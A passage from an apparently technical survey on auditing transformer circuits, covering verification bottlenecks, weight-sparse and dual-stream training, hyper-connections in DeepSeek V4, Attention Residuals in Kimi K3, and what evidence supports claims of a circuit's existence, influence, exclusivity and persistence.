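Much of the difficulty in scaling these proofs comes from sources other than the shared stream. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) observes that compact proofs and verified circuit discovery both still operate on small models because their techniques are hard to scale to modern transformers. Verifiers also struggle with networks that have no attention. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong, Shriver and colleagues identify memory as a bottleneck, since networks are growing faster than the memory of the graphics cards that verifiers run on. They divide the proof for one network into smaller problems and automatically refine the assumptions between them.

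Networks with an additive path can be certified. The photograph network that Hadad and colleagues certified has skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output as the residual stream does. The same paper reports that verifiers now routinely certify moderately large networks of this type. Transformers remain harder to certify.

Attention accounts for part of the difference. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) describe transformer verification as at a very early stage and single out the products of queries and keys. Both numbers in these products are uncertain, whereas in an ordinary layer the verifier multiplies an uncertain number by a known weight. If a query entry $q$ and a key entry $k$ each lie between −1 and 1, a standard upper bound for their product is the plane $q - k + 1$. At $q = k = 0$, the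 bound is 1 and the true product is 0. A score in GPT-2 small adds 64 such products and divides by 8, so the excess can reach 8, which is the whole safety margin in the illustrative contract for the previous-token head. Liu and colleagues get tighter results by combining two planes, but they tested only small classifiers and TinyBERT, a compact language model. They proved that small input changes do not alter the model's classification, but did not prove what any circuit does.

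Somani measured a similar effect in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters. Encoding one connection of the quote circuit took roughly 113,000 logical statements with a normalization step designed for verification, 66,000 without normalization, and 31,000 without normalization and with a program in place of the query-key products. All three versions had a residual stream, so its presence doesn't explain the differences. Crowding in the stream also explains little of why the compact proofs failed inside a single head, because that head shared its stream with only the embedding.

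Other results do point to the stream. When Somani replaced attention heads with programs and retrained the small model as a whole, the model recovered its performance by bypassing the programs. Because the stream is shared, nothing in the architecture prevented another component from taking over. The bracket circuit that needed all 144 heads suggests a similar spread of work, though it does not prove that the stream caused it. A proof of patching robustness also has to include every component outside the circuit, because any of them may influence it. In an architecture with few connections, the auditor could leave most of them out.

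Verification is currently limited mainly by the computation it requires, which is already a problem in networks with a few dozen components. Even a much faster verifier would have to account for backup routes and the many small influences on each component that reads from the stream. For some behaviours, it might only confirm that the smallest exact circuit is nearly the whole model.

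## Training models whose components read and write less

Ordinary training does not discourage a component from reading or writing along any direction it can reach, so an auditor of a finished model starts with components that use many directions. Developers could instead train models whose components use few. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) forces most of a model's weights to zero, so that each component reads or writes only a few entries of the residual stream. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits the stream in two and lets attention write only to one part and the feed-forward layers only to the other.

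### Holding most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand ended up nonzero.

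A model with sparse weight matrices has to use particular entries of the stream, because rotating the stream would fill those matrices with nonzero weights. Individual entries have no such role in a dense model. If a component's weights for an entry are all zero, the component does not read or write that entry. If one component writes to no entry that another reads, their coupling coefficient is exactly zero.

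Suppose a model has eight blocks, a residual stream of 2,048 entries and 8,192 neurons in each MLP. If the model is dense, all 65,536 neurons can write to every entry. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, an average of about 65 neurons write to each entry, few enough for an auditor to list.

Gao and colleagues impose sparsity on reads and writes, not on the stream. The stream is still a running sum, and normalization still couples all its entries. Their models also have a milder limit on activations, which keeps only the largest quarter of the values at each read, write and internal step. This limit also couples neurons, because strong activations elsewhere in a layer can silence a neuron that no weight connects to them.

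### Circuits one-sixteenth the size

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they trained a mask that keeps or deletes nodes. A node is a neuron, one entry of a head's query, key or value vector, or one entry of the stream as a layer reads or writes it. Deleted nodes stay fixed at their averages over the training text. The mask's training rewards accuracy and keeping few nodes, with a target loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 per cent for the right continuation.

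A circuit's size is its number of edges, the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. At equal task loss, circuits in a sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted ordinary code about equally well. Deleting only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

The clearest example closes a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

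1. The string opens with a token made up of a bracket and a single or double quotation mark.
2. At that position, two neurons in the first MLP produce two signals in the stream. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A head in a later layer reads the first signal into its key and the second into its value.
4. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the position with the large key, where the string opened.
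5. The head copies the value from there, and its sign determines which closing mark gets the higher score.

The researchers checked step 4 by fixing the query at a constant on all training text, which raised the prediction loss by only 0.000026 nats per token. An edge here is a single weight, whereas the connections in Somani's quote circuit joined whole heads or MLPs.

### The other 32 edges

The circuit's four main parts are the two neurons, the head's query-key channel and its value channel. Together they have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues take the low total as a sign that researchers could understand the circuit without examples of the task. A contract has to cover all 41 edges, including the 32 that the circuit doesn't use.

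Some of these edges may bring in signals from entries that have nothing to do with quotation marks. Let $U$ be a neuron's unused inputs, $w_i$ their weights, $\hat{x}_i$ the normalized entries they read and $\mu_i$ the averages of those entries. If the circuit tolerates a change of $\tau$ in the neuron's input, the contract has to assume

$$\left|\sum_{i \in U} w_i\,(\hat{x}_i - \mu_i)\right| \le \tau.$$

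The pruning test covers only the case where this sum is zero, because it fixes every unused input at its average. But the condition involves only a few entries of the stream, so it is far easier to check than a condition on a head in GPT-2 small, whose reads can cover 192 dimensions. The guarantee should include unused output edges, because they show which other entries change when the neuron is active. Each edge leads to an entry that dozens of other components may share, so the auditor also has to look up those components.

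The interfaces of the other two circuits that Gao and colleagues worked out by hand are longer.

| Circuit | Main parts | Edges to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 |
| Tracking whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 | 100 |
| Counting how deeply lists are nested | 6 | 283 |

The figure for the nesting circuit excludes 59 further neurons and attention channels that the simplified description omits, which add 1,217 edges. Still, the circuit shows how a contract's assumptions can be derived from a known mechanism. One head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, and another compares the average with a threshold. A long list dilutes the average, and an unmatched bracket in a comment raises it. Gao and colleagues found that both changes cause errors in the complete model, and that long lists also cause errors in dense models of similar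 ability. A contract for this circuit would therefore have to limit the length of the text and exclude unmatched brackets.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

The pruning method is the weakest part of this evidence. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But pruning also found circuits for nonsensical behaviour, such as continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough to do this with more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about ten for the sensible version with "he" and "she".

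Pruning can also change what the remaining parts do. One head normally attends to the name in the sentence but attends equally to every token in the pruned model. The circuit still works because the remaining value channels respond almost only to names.

In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The sentences used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81 per cent of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong. A contract based on one of those circuits would be misleading about sentences outside the test.

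Part of the problem is normalization, which amplifies the little that the circuit writes once most of the nodes are deleted. When Drori fixed the normalization divisors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. A commenter on the post adds that a search free to delete any nodes can choose ones whose effects cancel, and recommends deleting random or adversarially chosen subsets instead. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing deleted nodes at their averages is a lenient test. In early experiments, they found it much harder to pass a test that gives deleted nodes any value they take on ordinary text. That test is closer to what a contract requires.

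Drori criticizes the pruning method but takes no position on whether sparse training is promising. The criticism also doesn't affect the count of 41 edges, because that count comes from the full model's weights. An auditor can therefore trust the list of what the string-closing components connect to more than the explanation of what they do.

### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid pruning by studying single weights on ordinary text. They set a weight to zero, find the positions where the predictions change most, and have a language model write short Python functions that pick out such positions. To test a function, they restore the weight only at the positions the function picks out, and then only at the others. They count the function as a good description if restoring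 the weight recovers at least 75 per cent of the lost performance at the chosen positions and at most 25 per cent at the others.

On new text, descriptions passed reliably for 15 per cent of the nonzero weights sampled from the OpenAI model and 9.6 per cent of those from Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent for two dense models.

Descriptions like these could shorten the clauses for the 32 unused edges. If a connection matters only next to digits, for instance, the auditor can ignore it elsewhere, at least in a statistical contract. But most nonzero weights still lack a reliable description, and a description shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The method also failed to describe one weight in the string-closing circuit, which affects predictions inside an open string, until the functions could examine the eight preceding tokens.

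### Bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips multiply scattered numbers more slowly than full blocks of numbers, and Gao and colleagues argue that even specialized hardware could not close the gap. They do not expect sparse models to match frontier models, but hope to build them up to the level of GPT-3. Barez and colleagues report that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult.

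Gao and colleagues therefore tried using a sparse model to interpret a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate between the two models' streams before every attention layer and MLP. The training rewarded matching the dense model's predictions even when a run started in one model, crossed a bridge and finished in the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and carried the change across a bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

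A bridge could supply part of the dictionary of directions that a dense stream lacks. To use the bridge in a contract for the dense model, an auditor would need limits on the translation error and on interference from everything the sparse model does not represent. The auditor also cannot assume that separately trained sparse and dense models share circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained both kinds to predict steps in simple proofs and found that the connections in the models' circuits overlapped little, in some cases hardly more than chance.

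### One stream for attention and one for feed-forward layers

Kerce and Fox restrict who may write where. Some other recent models also keep several streams, but for performance. In the Dual-Stream Transformer, the usual vector is a sum of two:

$$x = x_t + x_e.$$

The token stream $x_t$ starts as the token's embedding, and only attention adds to it. The context stream $x_e$ starts at zero, and only feed-forward layers add to it. The feed-forward layers and the attention heads' queries and keys read the sum of the two streams, while the heads' values come from $x_t$ alone.

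Because of this last rule, a head never copies feed-forward output. That output stays at its own position and can affect other positions only by changing where heads attend. A head's contract would therefore include feed-forward output in the clause on attention but not in the clause on copied content. But a neuron reads the sum, so it has no protection from interference.

A further option is to divide both streams into slices, one for each head. With independent mixing, a head takes its values only from its own slice and writes only there, and a feed-forward layer can follow the same rule. Normalization inside the blocks also works slice by slice. In a model with six layers of six heads, only six heads then write to each slice of the token stream, one per layer. Kronecker mixing also lets content pass between slices, scaled by one number for each pair of slices, so a six-by-six table describes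 the whole exchange. Queries and keys remain dense in every variant, so anything in either stream can still affect where a head attends.

Kerce and Fox measured the price of these restrictions in two experiments with different vocabularies and training lengths.

| Experiment | Variant | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams | one stream | 2.58 | |
| | two streams | 2.67 | 0.09 |
| | two streams, token stream frozen | 2.66 | 0.08 |
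| Mixing | dense | 2.42 | |
| | Kronecker attention | 2.48 | 0.06 |
| | independent attention | 2.50 | 0.08 |
| | independent attention and feed-forward layers | 2.62 | 0.20 |

An increase of 0.20 means that the probability of the right token typically falls by about 18 per cent. All the models in the mixing experiment already have two streams, so these increases are in addition to the one caused by splitting the stream. Neither experiment includes an ordinary transformer, with one stream and dense mixing. The models have fewer than 30 million parameters and learned from school materials, and Kerce and Fox warn that the loss in performance may grow with scale.

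Removing the token stream from a trained model raised the loss from 2.85 to 3.89, and removing the context stream instead raised it to 3.12. Both streams therefore carry something the model needs, but the test does not show that the model uses them for separate jobs.

### Which clauses each design supplies

In the frozen variant, the token stream always equals the original embeddings, and attention and feed-forward layers both write to the context stream. An auditor can no longer tell which of the two kinds of layer wrote what, but each attention value has a fixed meaning because it depends only on the token at the source position. With a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, an auditor could list every vector a head can copy.

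| Design | Few readers and writers | Named writers | Fixed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | yes, through exact zeros | yes, listed for each entry | for some entries and weights |
| Two streams, dense mixing | no | by type of component | no |
| Two streams, independent mixing | yes, except for queries and keys | yes, listed for each slice | no |
| Frozen token stream, dense mixing | no | no | for the values that heads copy |

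None of these designs limits the total that reaches a reader. If a neuron reads four entries and 65 others write to each entry, the auditor still has to bound the sum of their writes. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) comes closer to such a limit by letting only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP be active at a time. In its five-layer model, at most 40 neurons can write at any one position. If a reader tolerates a total of 0.5, each active neuron may contribute 0.0125, whereas dividing the total equally among all 40,960 neurons would allow each about 0.00001. The drawback is that whether a neuron is active depends on the rest of its layer.

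### The price of narrower interfaces

Korznikov and colleagues' model predicts text about as well as a dense model with an eighth as many neurons, so its main drawback is the extra width. Restricting the components of an existing model can require less of a sacrifice, but the restriction is less complete. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model further until its heads used only 0.44 per cent of their links between positions. The loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. In GPT-2, where 0.22 per cent of the links remained, a head has far fewer than one link per position on average. At most positions it therefore adds nothing that varies with the text, which is a strong frame condition. When a head is active, though, it can read and write in as many directions as before.

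Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a trained weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones. This creates units with few read and write edges, without training a sparse model from scratch. In their test on a model with 27 billion parameters, they replaced only a single matrix. They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices at once only in GPT-2 small, where they had to train the nonzero values further to limit the accumulated error. An audit would again apply to the modified model, not the original.

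Some results suggest that components can be made clearer without losing capability. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) adds a training pressure that makes units more independent and easier to edit one at a time, with quality equal to a conventional model's. A related model in *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) has feed-forward units that perform named logical operations, also at equal quality. Such units would give a contract the fixed meanings that the split stream lacks, but the auditor would still have to find out which other components can disturb them.

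## Auditing models with several streams or selectable layer outputs

Developers of large models have also changed the residual stream, but to improve performance rather than to make components easier to audit. Several leading open-weight models of 2026 no longer add every output to a single vector. DeepSeek V4 keeps four streams at each token position and mixes them from layer to layer. Kimi K3 stores earlier outputs and gives each layer a weighted average of them. An auditor therefore has to establish first what kind of residual path a model has.

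### Several streams in place of one

Hyper-connections replace the residual stream with $n$ parallel streams of the same width. Before each attention layer or MLP, the model combines the streams into one vector, using a read weight for each stream. The layer processes that vector as usual. The model then adds the layer's output to every stream, scaled by a write weight for each, while a mixing matrix redistributes the streams' old contents. If the rows of $X_l$ are the streams before layer $l$, and $F_l$ is the layer with its normalization, then

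$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l),$$

where $A_l$ contains the $n$ read weights, $C_l$ the $n$ write weights, and $B_l$ is the $n \times n$ mixing matrix.

Training was unstable with unrestricted mixing. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, found that the successive mixing matrices of a 27-billion-parameter model could together amplify a signal by a factor of almost 3,000. Their manifold-constrained version requires the entries of each matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. This makes each new stream a weighted average of the old ones before the layer adds its output. In the same model design, this version ended training with a loss 0.021 lower than a plain residual stream did.

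The model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) computes the weights from all four streams at a position. A sigmoid keeps each read weight between 0 and 1 and each write weight between 0 and 2. For the mixing matrix, the model starts from positive numbers and alternately rescales the columns and rows, 20 times in all.

These computations add entries to the interface. Each layer computes 4 read weights, 4 write weights and 16 mixing weights, so it reads the combined streams along 24 extra directions. A write along any of them can change how the layer reads from, writes to and mixes the streams.

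### One step with two streams

Suppose that the two streams are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, with read weights of 0.5 and 0.25. The layer receives

$$0.5\,(2, 0) + 0.25\,(0, 4) = (1, 1).$$

Say it returns $(2, -1)$, the write weights are 1 and 0.5, and the mixing matrix exchanges 10 per cent of the streams' contents. The new streams are the rows of

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3.8 & -0.6\\ 1.2 & 3.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

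Mixing left the sum of the streams at $(2, 4)$, and the write added 1.5 times the layer's output to it. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) proves that, in general, the average of the streams behaves exactly like the stream of an ordinary residual network. The new design therefore still has a shared running sum that every layer writes to, and only another write can cancel what is already there.

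In practice, 20 rescalings leave the column sums slightly off 1. Xie and colleagues found that the gain over many layers could reach about 1.6. *mHC-lite* (2026) avoids this drift by constructing matrices that satisfy the condition exactly.

If the next layer has read weights of 0.1 and 0.9, it receives $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$ times the output just written. With the read weights reversed, it would receive 0.95 times that output. *Attention Residuals* (2026), by the Kimi team at Moonshot AI, derives the factor for any earlier layer $i$ and later layer $l$. In the notation used here, it is

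$$m_{i \to l} = A_l\, B_{l-1} \cdots B_{i+1}\, C_i.$$

In a plain stream this factor is always 1. Here it varies with the text, but it is never exactly zero because all the weights are positive. A worst-case contract for DeepSeek V4 has to allow for a factor of up to 8, since there are four streams, each with a read weight of at most 1 and a write weight of at most 2.

The constraint on mixing also protects less against small errors than it seems to. Mixing cannot amplify an error if the matrices stay the same, but an error in the streams can also change the matrices.

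Some models have several streams but no mixing matrix. Raschka's *Gated Residuals* describes one, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has four streams. The factor then simplifies to $A_l C_i$, so an auditor needs only the weights of the reader and the writer, not those of the layers in between.

### How DeepSeek V4 uses its four streams

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, measured the weights in V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, on ordinary web text. The model has 43 blocks, and therefore 86 attention layers and MLPs. For each layer, the researchers converted the read weights into shares $p_1, \dots, p_4$ that sum to 1, did the same for the write weights, and calculated an effective number of streams:

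$$\frac{1}{p_1^2 + p_2^2 + p_3^2 + p_4^2}.$$

The result is 4 if the shares are equal and 1 if one stream has the whole share. Shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent give 1.9. The average over all layers was 2.00 for reading and 1.78 for writing, so a typical layer effectively uses about two of the four streams.

These two streams change with depth. In the first 22 blocks, streams 0 and 1 had the largest read weight in 32 of 44 layers. In the last 21 blocks, streams 2 and 3 had it in 36 of 42. In 38 per cent of layers, the main stream for reading differed from the main stream for writing. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* found that in smaller models, signals and interpretable features can concentrate in one dominant stream, which makes such models much more like a single-stream transformer.

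Mixing happens mostly in the first half of V4-Flash. Zhao and colleagues compare the mixing matrix with one that leaves every stream unchanged, and report an average difference between entries of 0.046 in the first 22 blocks and 0.009 in the rest. With four streams, this means that each layer replaces about 9 per cent of a stream's contents with material from the others in the first half, and about 2 per cent in the second. At 2 per cent per layer, only about half of a stream's original contents would have stayed in it throughout 42 layers.

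The researchers tested which weights matter by changing them without retraining the model. The unmodified model had a perplexity (the exponential of the prediction loss) of 11.16 and an average score of 84.2 per cent on six tests.

| Change | Rise in perplexity | Change in average score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each layer's three largest read weights | 2.4% | −0.38 |
| Keep each layer's three largest write weights | 2.7% | −0.05 |
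| Keep each layer's two largest read weights | 12.1% | −2.92 |
| Keep each layer's two largest write weights | 14.0% | −6.59 |
| No mixing in the last 21 blocks | 1.9% | +0.04 |
| No mixing in the first 22 blocks | 41.4% | not reported |
| Mixing in the first 22 blocks fixed at its average | 0.2% | −0.25 |

The last three rows suggest that mixing could be constant in the first half of the model and absent in the second with little loss of performance, although the researchers tested the two changes separately. An auditor would then have far fewer variable weights to bound, but the contract would again apply to a modified model.

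Removing weak routes helps less. If every layer writes to three of the four streams and reads from three, any writer and any later reader still share at least two, so no pair of layers becomes separate. Pairs could become separate with two streams each, but accuracy starts to suffer at that point. With only two write weights, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 96 to 58 per cent while no other test lost more than 1.3 points, so a route that looks negligible on average can be essential to one behaviour.

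### Selecting from earlier outputs

*Attention Residuals* replaces the running sum with an average that each layer computes afresh. Let $v_0$ be the embedding and $v_i$ the output of layer $i$, counting attention layers and MLPs separately. The input to layer $l$ is

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\!\big(w_l \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1} \exp\!\big(w_l \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(v_j)\big)}.$$

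The vector $w_l$ is fixed after training, but the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ vary with the text because they are computed from layer outputs. In the Kimi team's tests, a plain model needed 1.25 times as much training computation to match the grouped version of this design.

In the earlier three-dimensional example, a neuron received 3 from a head and −1 from the embedding. Suppose now that the embedding has a score of 0 and the head's output a score of 2. The softmax gives them weights of 0.12 and 0.88, and the neuron reads

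$$0.88 \times 3 - 0.12 \times 1 = 2.52.$$

The embedding's interference has fallen from a third of the signal to less than 5 per cent, so selection can protect a reader.

Selecting among layer outputs also gives layers a new way to interfere with each other. Suppose that another layer writes a vector at right angles to the neuron's direction, with a score of 3. In a plain stream, this write could affect the neuron only through normalization. With selectable outputs, it receives 71 per cent of the weight, and the neuron's reading falls to 0.74. A change in one output alters both what the reader receives from that output and how much weight every output gets. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (Su, 2026) separates these two effects mathematically.

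Su's variant could give an auditor a cleaner contract. It computes the scores from only some entries of each output, such as the last quarter. A write that leaves those entries unchanged can alter the content of a reader's input but not the weights at that read. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the variant had a slightly lower loss than the original (2.71 versus 2.74).

### An address for each layer or group

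*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* calls the stored outputs individually addressable. Layer 30 can retrieve the output of layer 3 separately, which is impossible in a plain stream. No later component can erase that output, although it can still add an opposing one to the average. A contract could therefore guarantee that an output remains available, which is impossible in a plain stream because later components can cancel it. However, the model can only address the output of a whole attention layer or MLP, because it adds up the heads or neurons before storing the result.

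To save memory, Kimi K3 adds up the outputs of consecutive layers and stores one sum for each group, so a layer can weight earlier groups but not the individual outputs within them. Each layer takes a weighted average of the embedding, the sums of the completed groups and the partial sum of its own group. Su reports that K3's 93 blocks form eight groups, so this average covers at most nine vectors. Each group contains about 23 attention layers and MLPs in total, whose outputs all receive the same weight and can cancel one another. Within a group, the auditor still faces an ordinary running sum. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with smaller groups of eight layers each.

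Being able to select individual layer outputs is less useful if a layer gives them all similar weight. *Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) reports that the largest weight fell to about 0.2 in the deep layers of a 28-block model, and describes the weights as close to uniform. With 28 sources, equal weights would be about 0.04, so some preference remained.

This result may not apply to Kimi K3. Luo and colleagues used their own reimplementation, in which each source was the running total up to some depth. Neighbouring totals are nearly the same, so choosing between them makes little difference. The Kimi team's formula uses separate layer outputs, and *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the same formula. At about a billion parameters, the reimplementation also predicted text worse than a plain model, whereas the Kimi team found an improvement at every size.

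An auditor of a model that keeps its layer outputs separate could concentrate on fewer than all the sources, but not on just one or two. In a 16-block model, the Kimi team found that each layer gave most weight to the output just before it and that the embedding kept some weight throughout. For the last read of a 24-block model, Su found an effective number of 19 sources out of 49, or 3.6 out of 9 in the grouped version.

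Luo and colleagues propose storing only the change that each layer or group makes, which raises the largest weight to about 0.6. Their design keeps a plain stream and adds the selected changes to it. Reads become more selective, but every write still reaches every later layer through the plain stream.

### Non-influence and fixed meaning

None of these designs rules out influence from an earlier layer on a later one.

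| Design | What a reader can weight separately | Factor on an earlier layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stream | nothing | always 1 |
| Four constrained streams | each stream | above 0 and below 8 |
| Attention Residuals, separate outputs | each attention layer or MLP | above 0 and below 1 |
| Attention Residuals, grouped | each group | above 0 and below 1, the same for the whole group |

Softmax weights are never exactly zero, though a computer may round a tiny one down to zero. The auditor can calculate their range from the model's learned parameters. A normalized vector of $d$ entries has a length of at most $\sqrt{d}$, so no score can exceed $\sqrt{d}\,\|w_l\|$ in absolute value, with any learned scale folded into $w_l$. If this limit is 1 for each of nine sources, every source's weight lies between 1.7 and 48 per cent on any input. If the limit is much larger, the range runs from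 nearly 0 to nearly 100 per cent, which is too wide to be useful.

The designs do not supply fixed meanings either. An auditor cannot tell what a stream contains from its number, or what a vector's directions stand for from the layer that wrote it. The embedding in Attention Residuals is a partial exception, because it remains available as a separate source and depends only on the token.

The Kimi team tested some alternatives to Attention Residuals that would be easier to audit. In a 16-block model, a plain stream had a loss of 1.766 and Attention Residuals had a loss of 1.737. Replacing the variable weights with fixed learned ones gave 1.749, which keeps more than half of the improvement and would let an auditor read every weight directly from the model's parameters. Replacing the softmax with a sigmoid gave 1.741. Each source's weight then depends only on that source, so one write can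 no longer reduce the weights of the others.

### Which measurements to redo

The analysis of directions still largely applies to these models. Each read, write or mixing weight multiplies a whole vector by one number, so it scales a write without rotating it. The coupling coefficient therefore still measures how well two components' directions line up. To bound influence, the auditor also has to multiply the coefficient by the largest possible factor from the table.

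Most measurements made by running the model need more thought. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, point out that most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream. In a model with 781 million parameters and four streams, they patched each stream separately at each layer. They also set pairs of streams to zero and restored one of the two. Streams 1 and 3 had similar contents, but restoring stream 3 undid 82 per cent of the damage on average, compared with 67 per cent for stream 1. Measurements of similarity therefore cannot replace interventions. The model was weak, though, and could answer only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts.

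Peng and colleagues held the mixing matrices at their original values during their ablations. This isolates the effect of the missing contents but omits the change in the matrices that would occur if the component really failed. An auditor needs to measure the effect both with the matrices fixed and with them free to change, for the same reason that researchers measured entropy neurons with the normalization divisor fixed and then free to respond.

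Attention Residuals make even the simplest ablation ambiguous, because the auditor can either set a layer's output to zero or remove it from the softmax. In the example with three sources, if the auditor sets the third layer's output to zero, its score becomes 0, so it still takes 11 per cent of the weight, and the neuron reads 2.25. If the auditor removes the source from the softmax, the neuron reads 2.52. Measurements of self-repair also need to include the change in the weights, as another term in the sum that splits harm into deficit, release, backup and normalization.

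In a plain residual stream, every earlier write at a position passes through one vector, so an auditor can block every route there by patching that vector. In Attention Residuals, a patch to one layer's input leaves the stored outputs untouched, and later layers can read those directly. To block every route at a position, the auditor has to patch all four streams or all the stored vectors. The complete interface at a cut between two layers is therefore larger. According to Raschka, each stream has 4,096 entries in V4-Flash and 7,168 in V4-Pro, so four streams hold 16,384 and 28,672 numbers per token. Late in Kimi K3, nine vectors of 7,168 entries hold 64,512.

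Researchers have started to adapt their tools. The repository *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* contains versions of a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change in an internal vector affects a later layer. The version that did best in its comparison treats the hyper-connection weights as constants. This assumption may be reasonable for exploring the model, but a contract would need a separate limit on how much those weights can change.

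An auditor may also have to look for the components again. The forum post *mhc interp 1 previous token heads become attention sinks* reports that in small models with constrained hyper-connections, heads that would usually attend to the previous token act as attention sinks instead, sending most of their attention to a token with little relevant content. Induction heads stayed much the same. This work is preliminary, but a contract written for GPT-2's previous-token head may have no obvious component to apply to in such a model.

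## Deciding what an audit of circuits may claim

Whatever kind of residual path a model has, someone has to accept or reject the audit report, and the evidence they need depends on what the report claims. Suppose it states that two attention heads determine the closing quotation mark in a text. This could mean that the heads can determine it, that they do so on the texts tested, that nothing else in the model does, or that they will still do so after the next update.

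| Claim | What it states | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | some small set of components can produce the behaviour | one set that works on new inputs |
| Influence | changing these components changes the behaviour on stated inputs | interventions on a sample of those inputs, or a proof for all of them |
| Exclusivity | nothing else in the model produces the behaviour | a limit on the effect of every other component |
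| Persistence | the other claims still hold after fine-tuning | a limit on what fine-tuning changes, or new tests |

An auditor can test claims of existence and influence by running the whole model. In each run the stream already contains whatever the other components write, so the measurement includes their interference. Claims of exclusivity concern components the auditor did not intervene on, and claims of persistence concern future weights. Both need a frame condition, which states what stays unchanged.

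### One report, four claims

Somani's work on the quotation-mark circuit in a rebuilt model the size of GPT-2 small contains evidence on all four claims. The existence claim is the best supported, because of a proof that covers the 1,280 listed prompts. The claim is limited to those prompts because a solver found a counterexample outside the list, in an older set of short synthetic inputs.

The evidence for influence comes from the full model. When Somani removed every component of the circuit that the search had first selected, the model got only 710 of the 1,280 prompts right. A model that always gave the same answer would get 640 right, because half of the prompts need a single mark and half a double one.

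An audit can't claim that circuit's two attention heads are exclusive, because the backup route gets 1,256 prompts right without them. Such a claim would need a limit on what every other component writes towards the scores of the two marks.

The most instructive evidence is on whether a claim stays true after retraining. With programs in place of both heads' attention calculations, the model made a few errors, so Somani retrained the whole model. Retraining fixed the errors, but the model bypassed the programs, as the small model had. Removing both heads no longer changed any answers, because the backup route had taken over the remaining 24 prompts. An auditor who checked only the answers would have seen an improvement, although the claim that the model needs these heads had become false.

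Somani then froze every parameter outside the two heads, recorded a digital fingerprint of the frozen values, and trained only parameters that have no effect once the heads are gone. Let $M_0$ and $M_1$ be the model before and after this training, and let the superscript $-H$ mean that the heads are removed. Then

$$M_1^{-H}(x) = M_0^{-H}(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

If training updates only the audited heads, removing those heads also removes everything the training changed. The model without the heads is therefore the same before and after training. This frame condition needs no testing, and it covers every input, not just the listed prompts. It means that training cannot create a new backup route, and the count without the heads stayed at exactly 1,256 in all three versions of the experiment. But the condition doesn't hold for updates outside the audited heads, and most developers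 want to change much more than those heads.

### The price of each claim

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated how many experiments such claims require in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last token with the same heads' outputs on another prompt. They counted the set as sufficient if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer more than 90 per cent of the time.

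Suppose that a set of heads succeeds with probability $p$ and that the threshold is $\tau$. The information that each trial gives, on average, against the claim being false is

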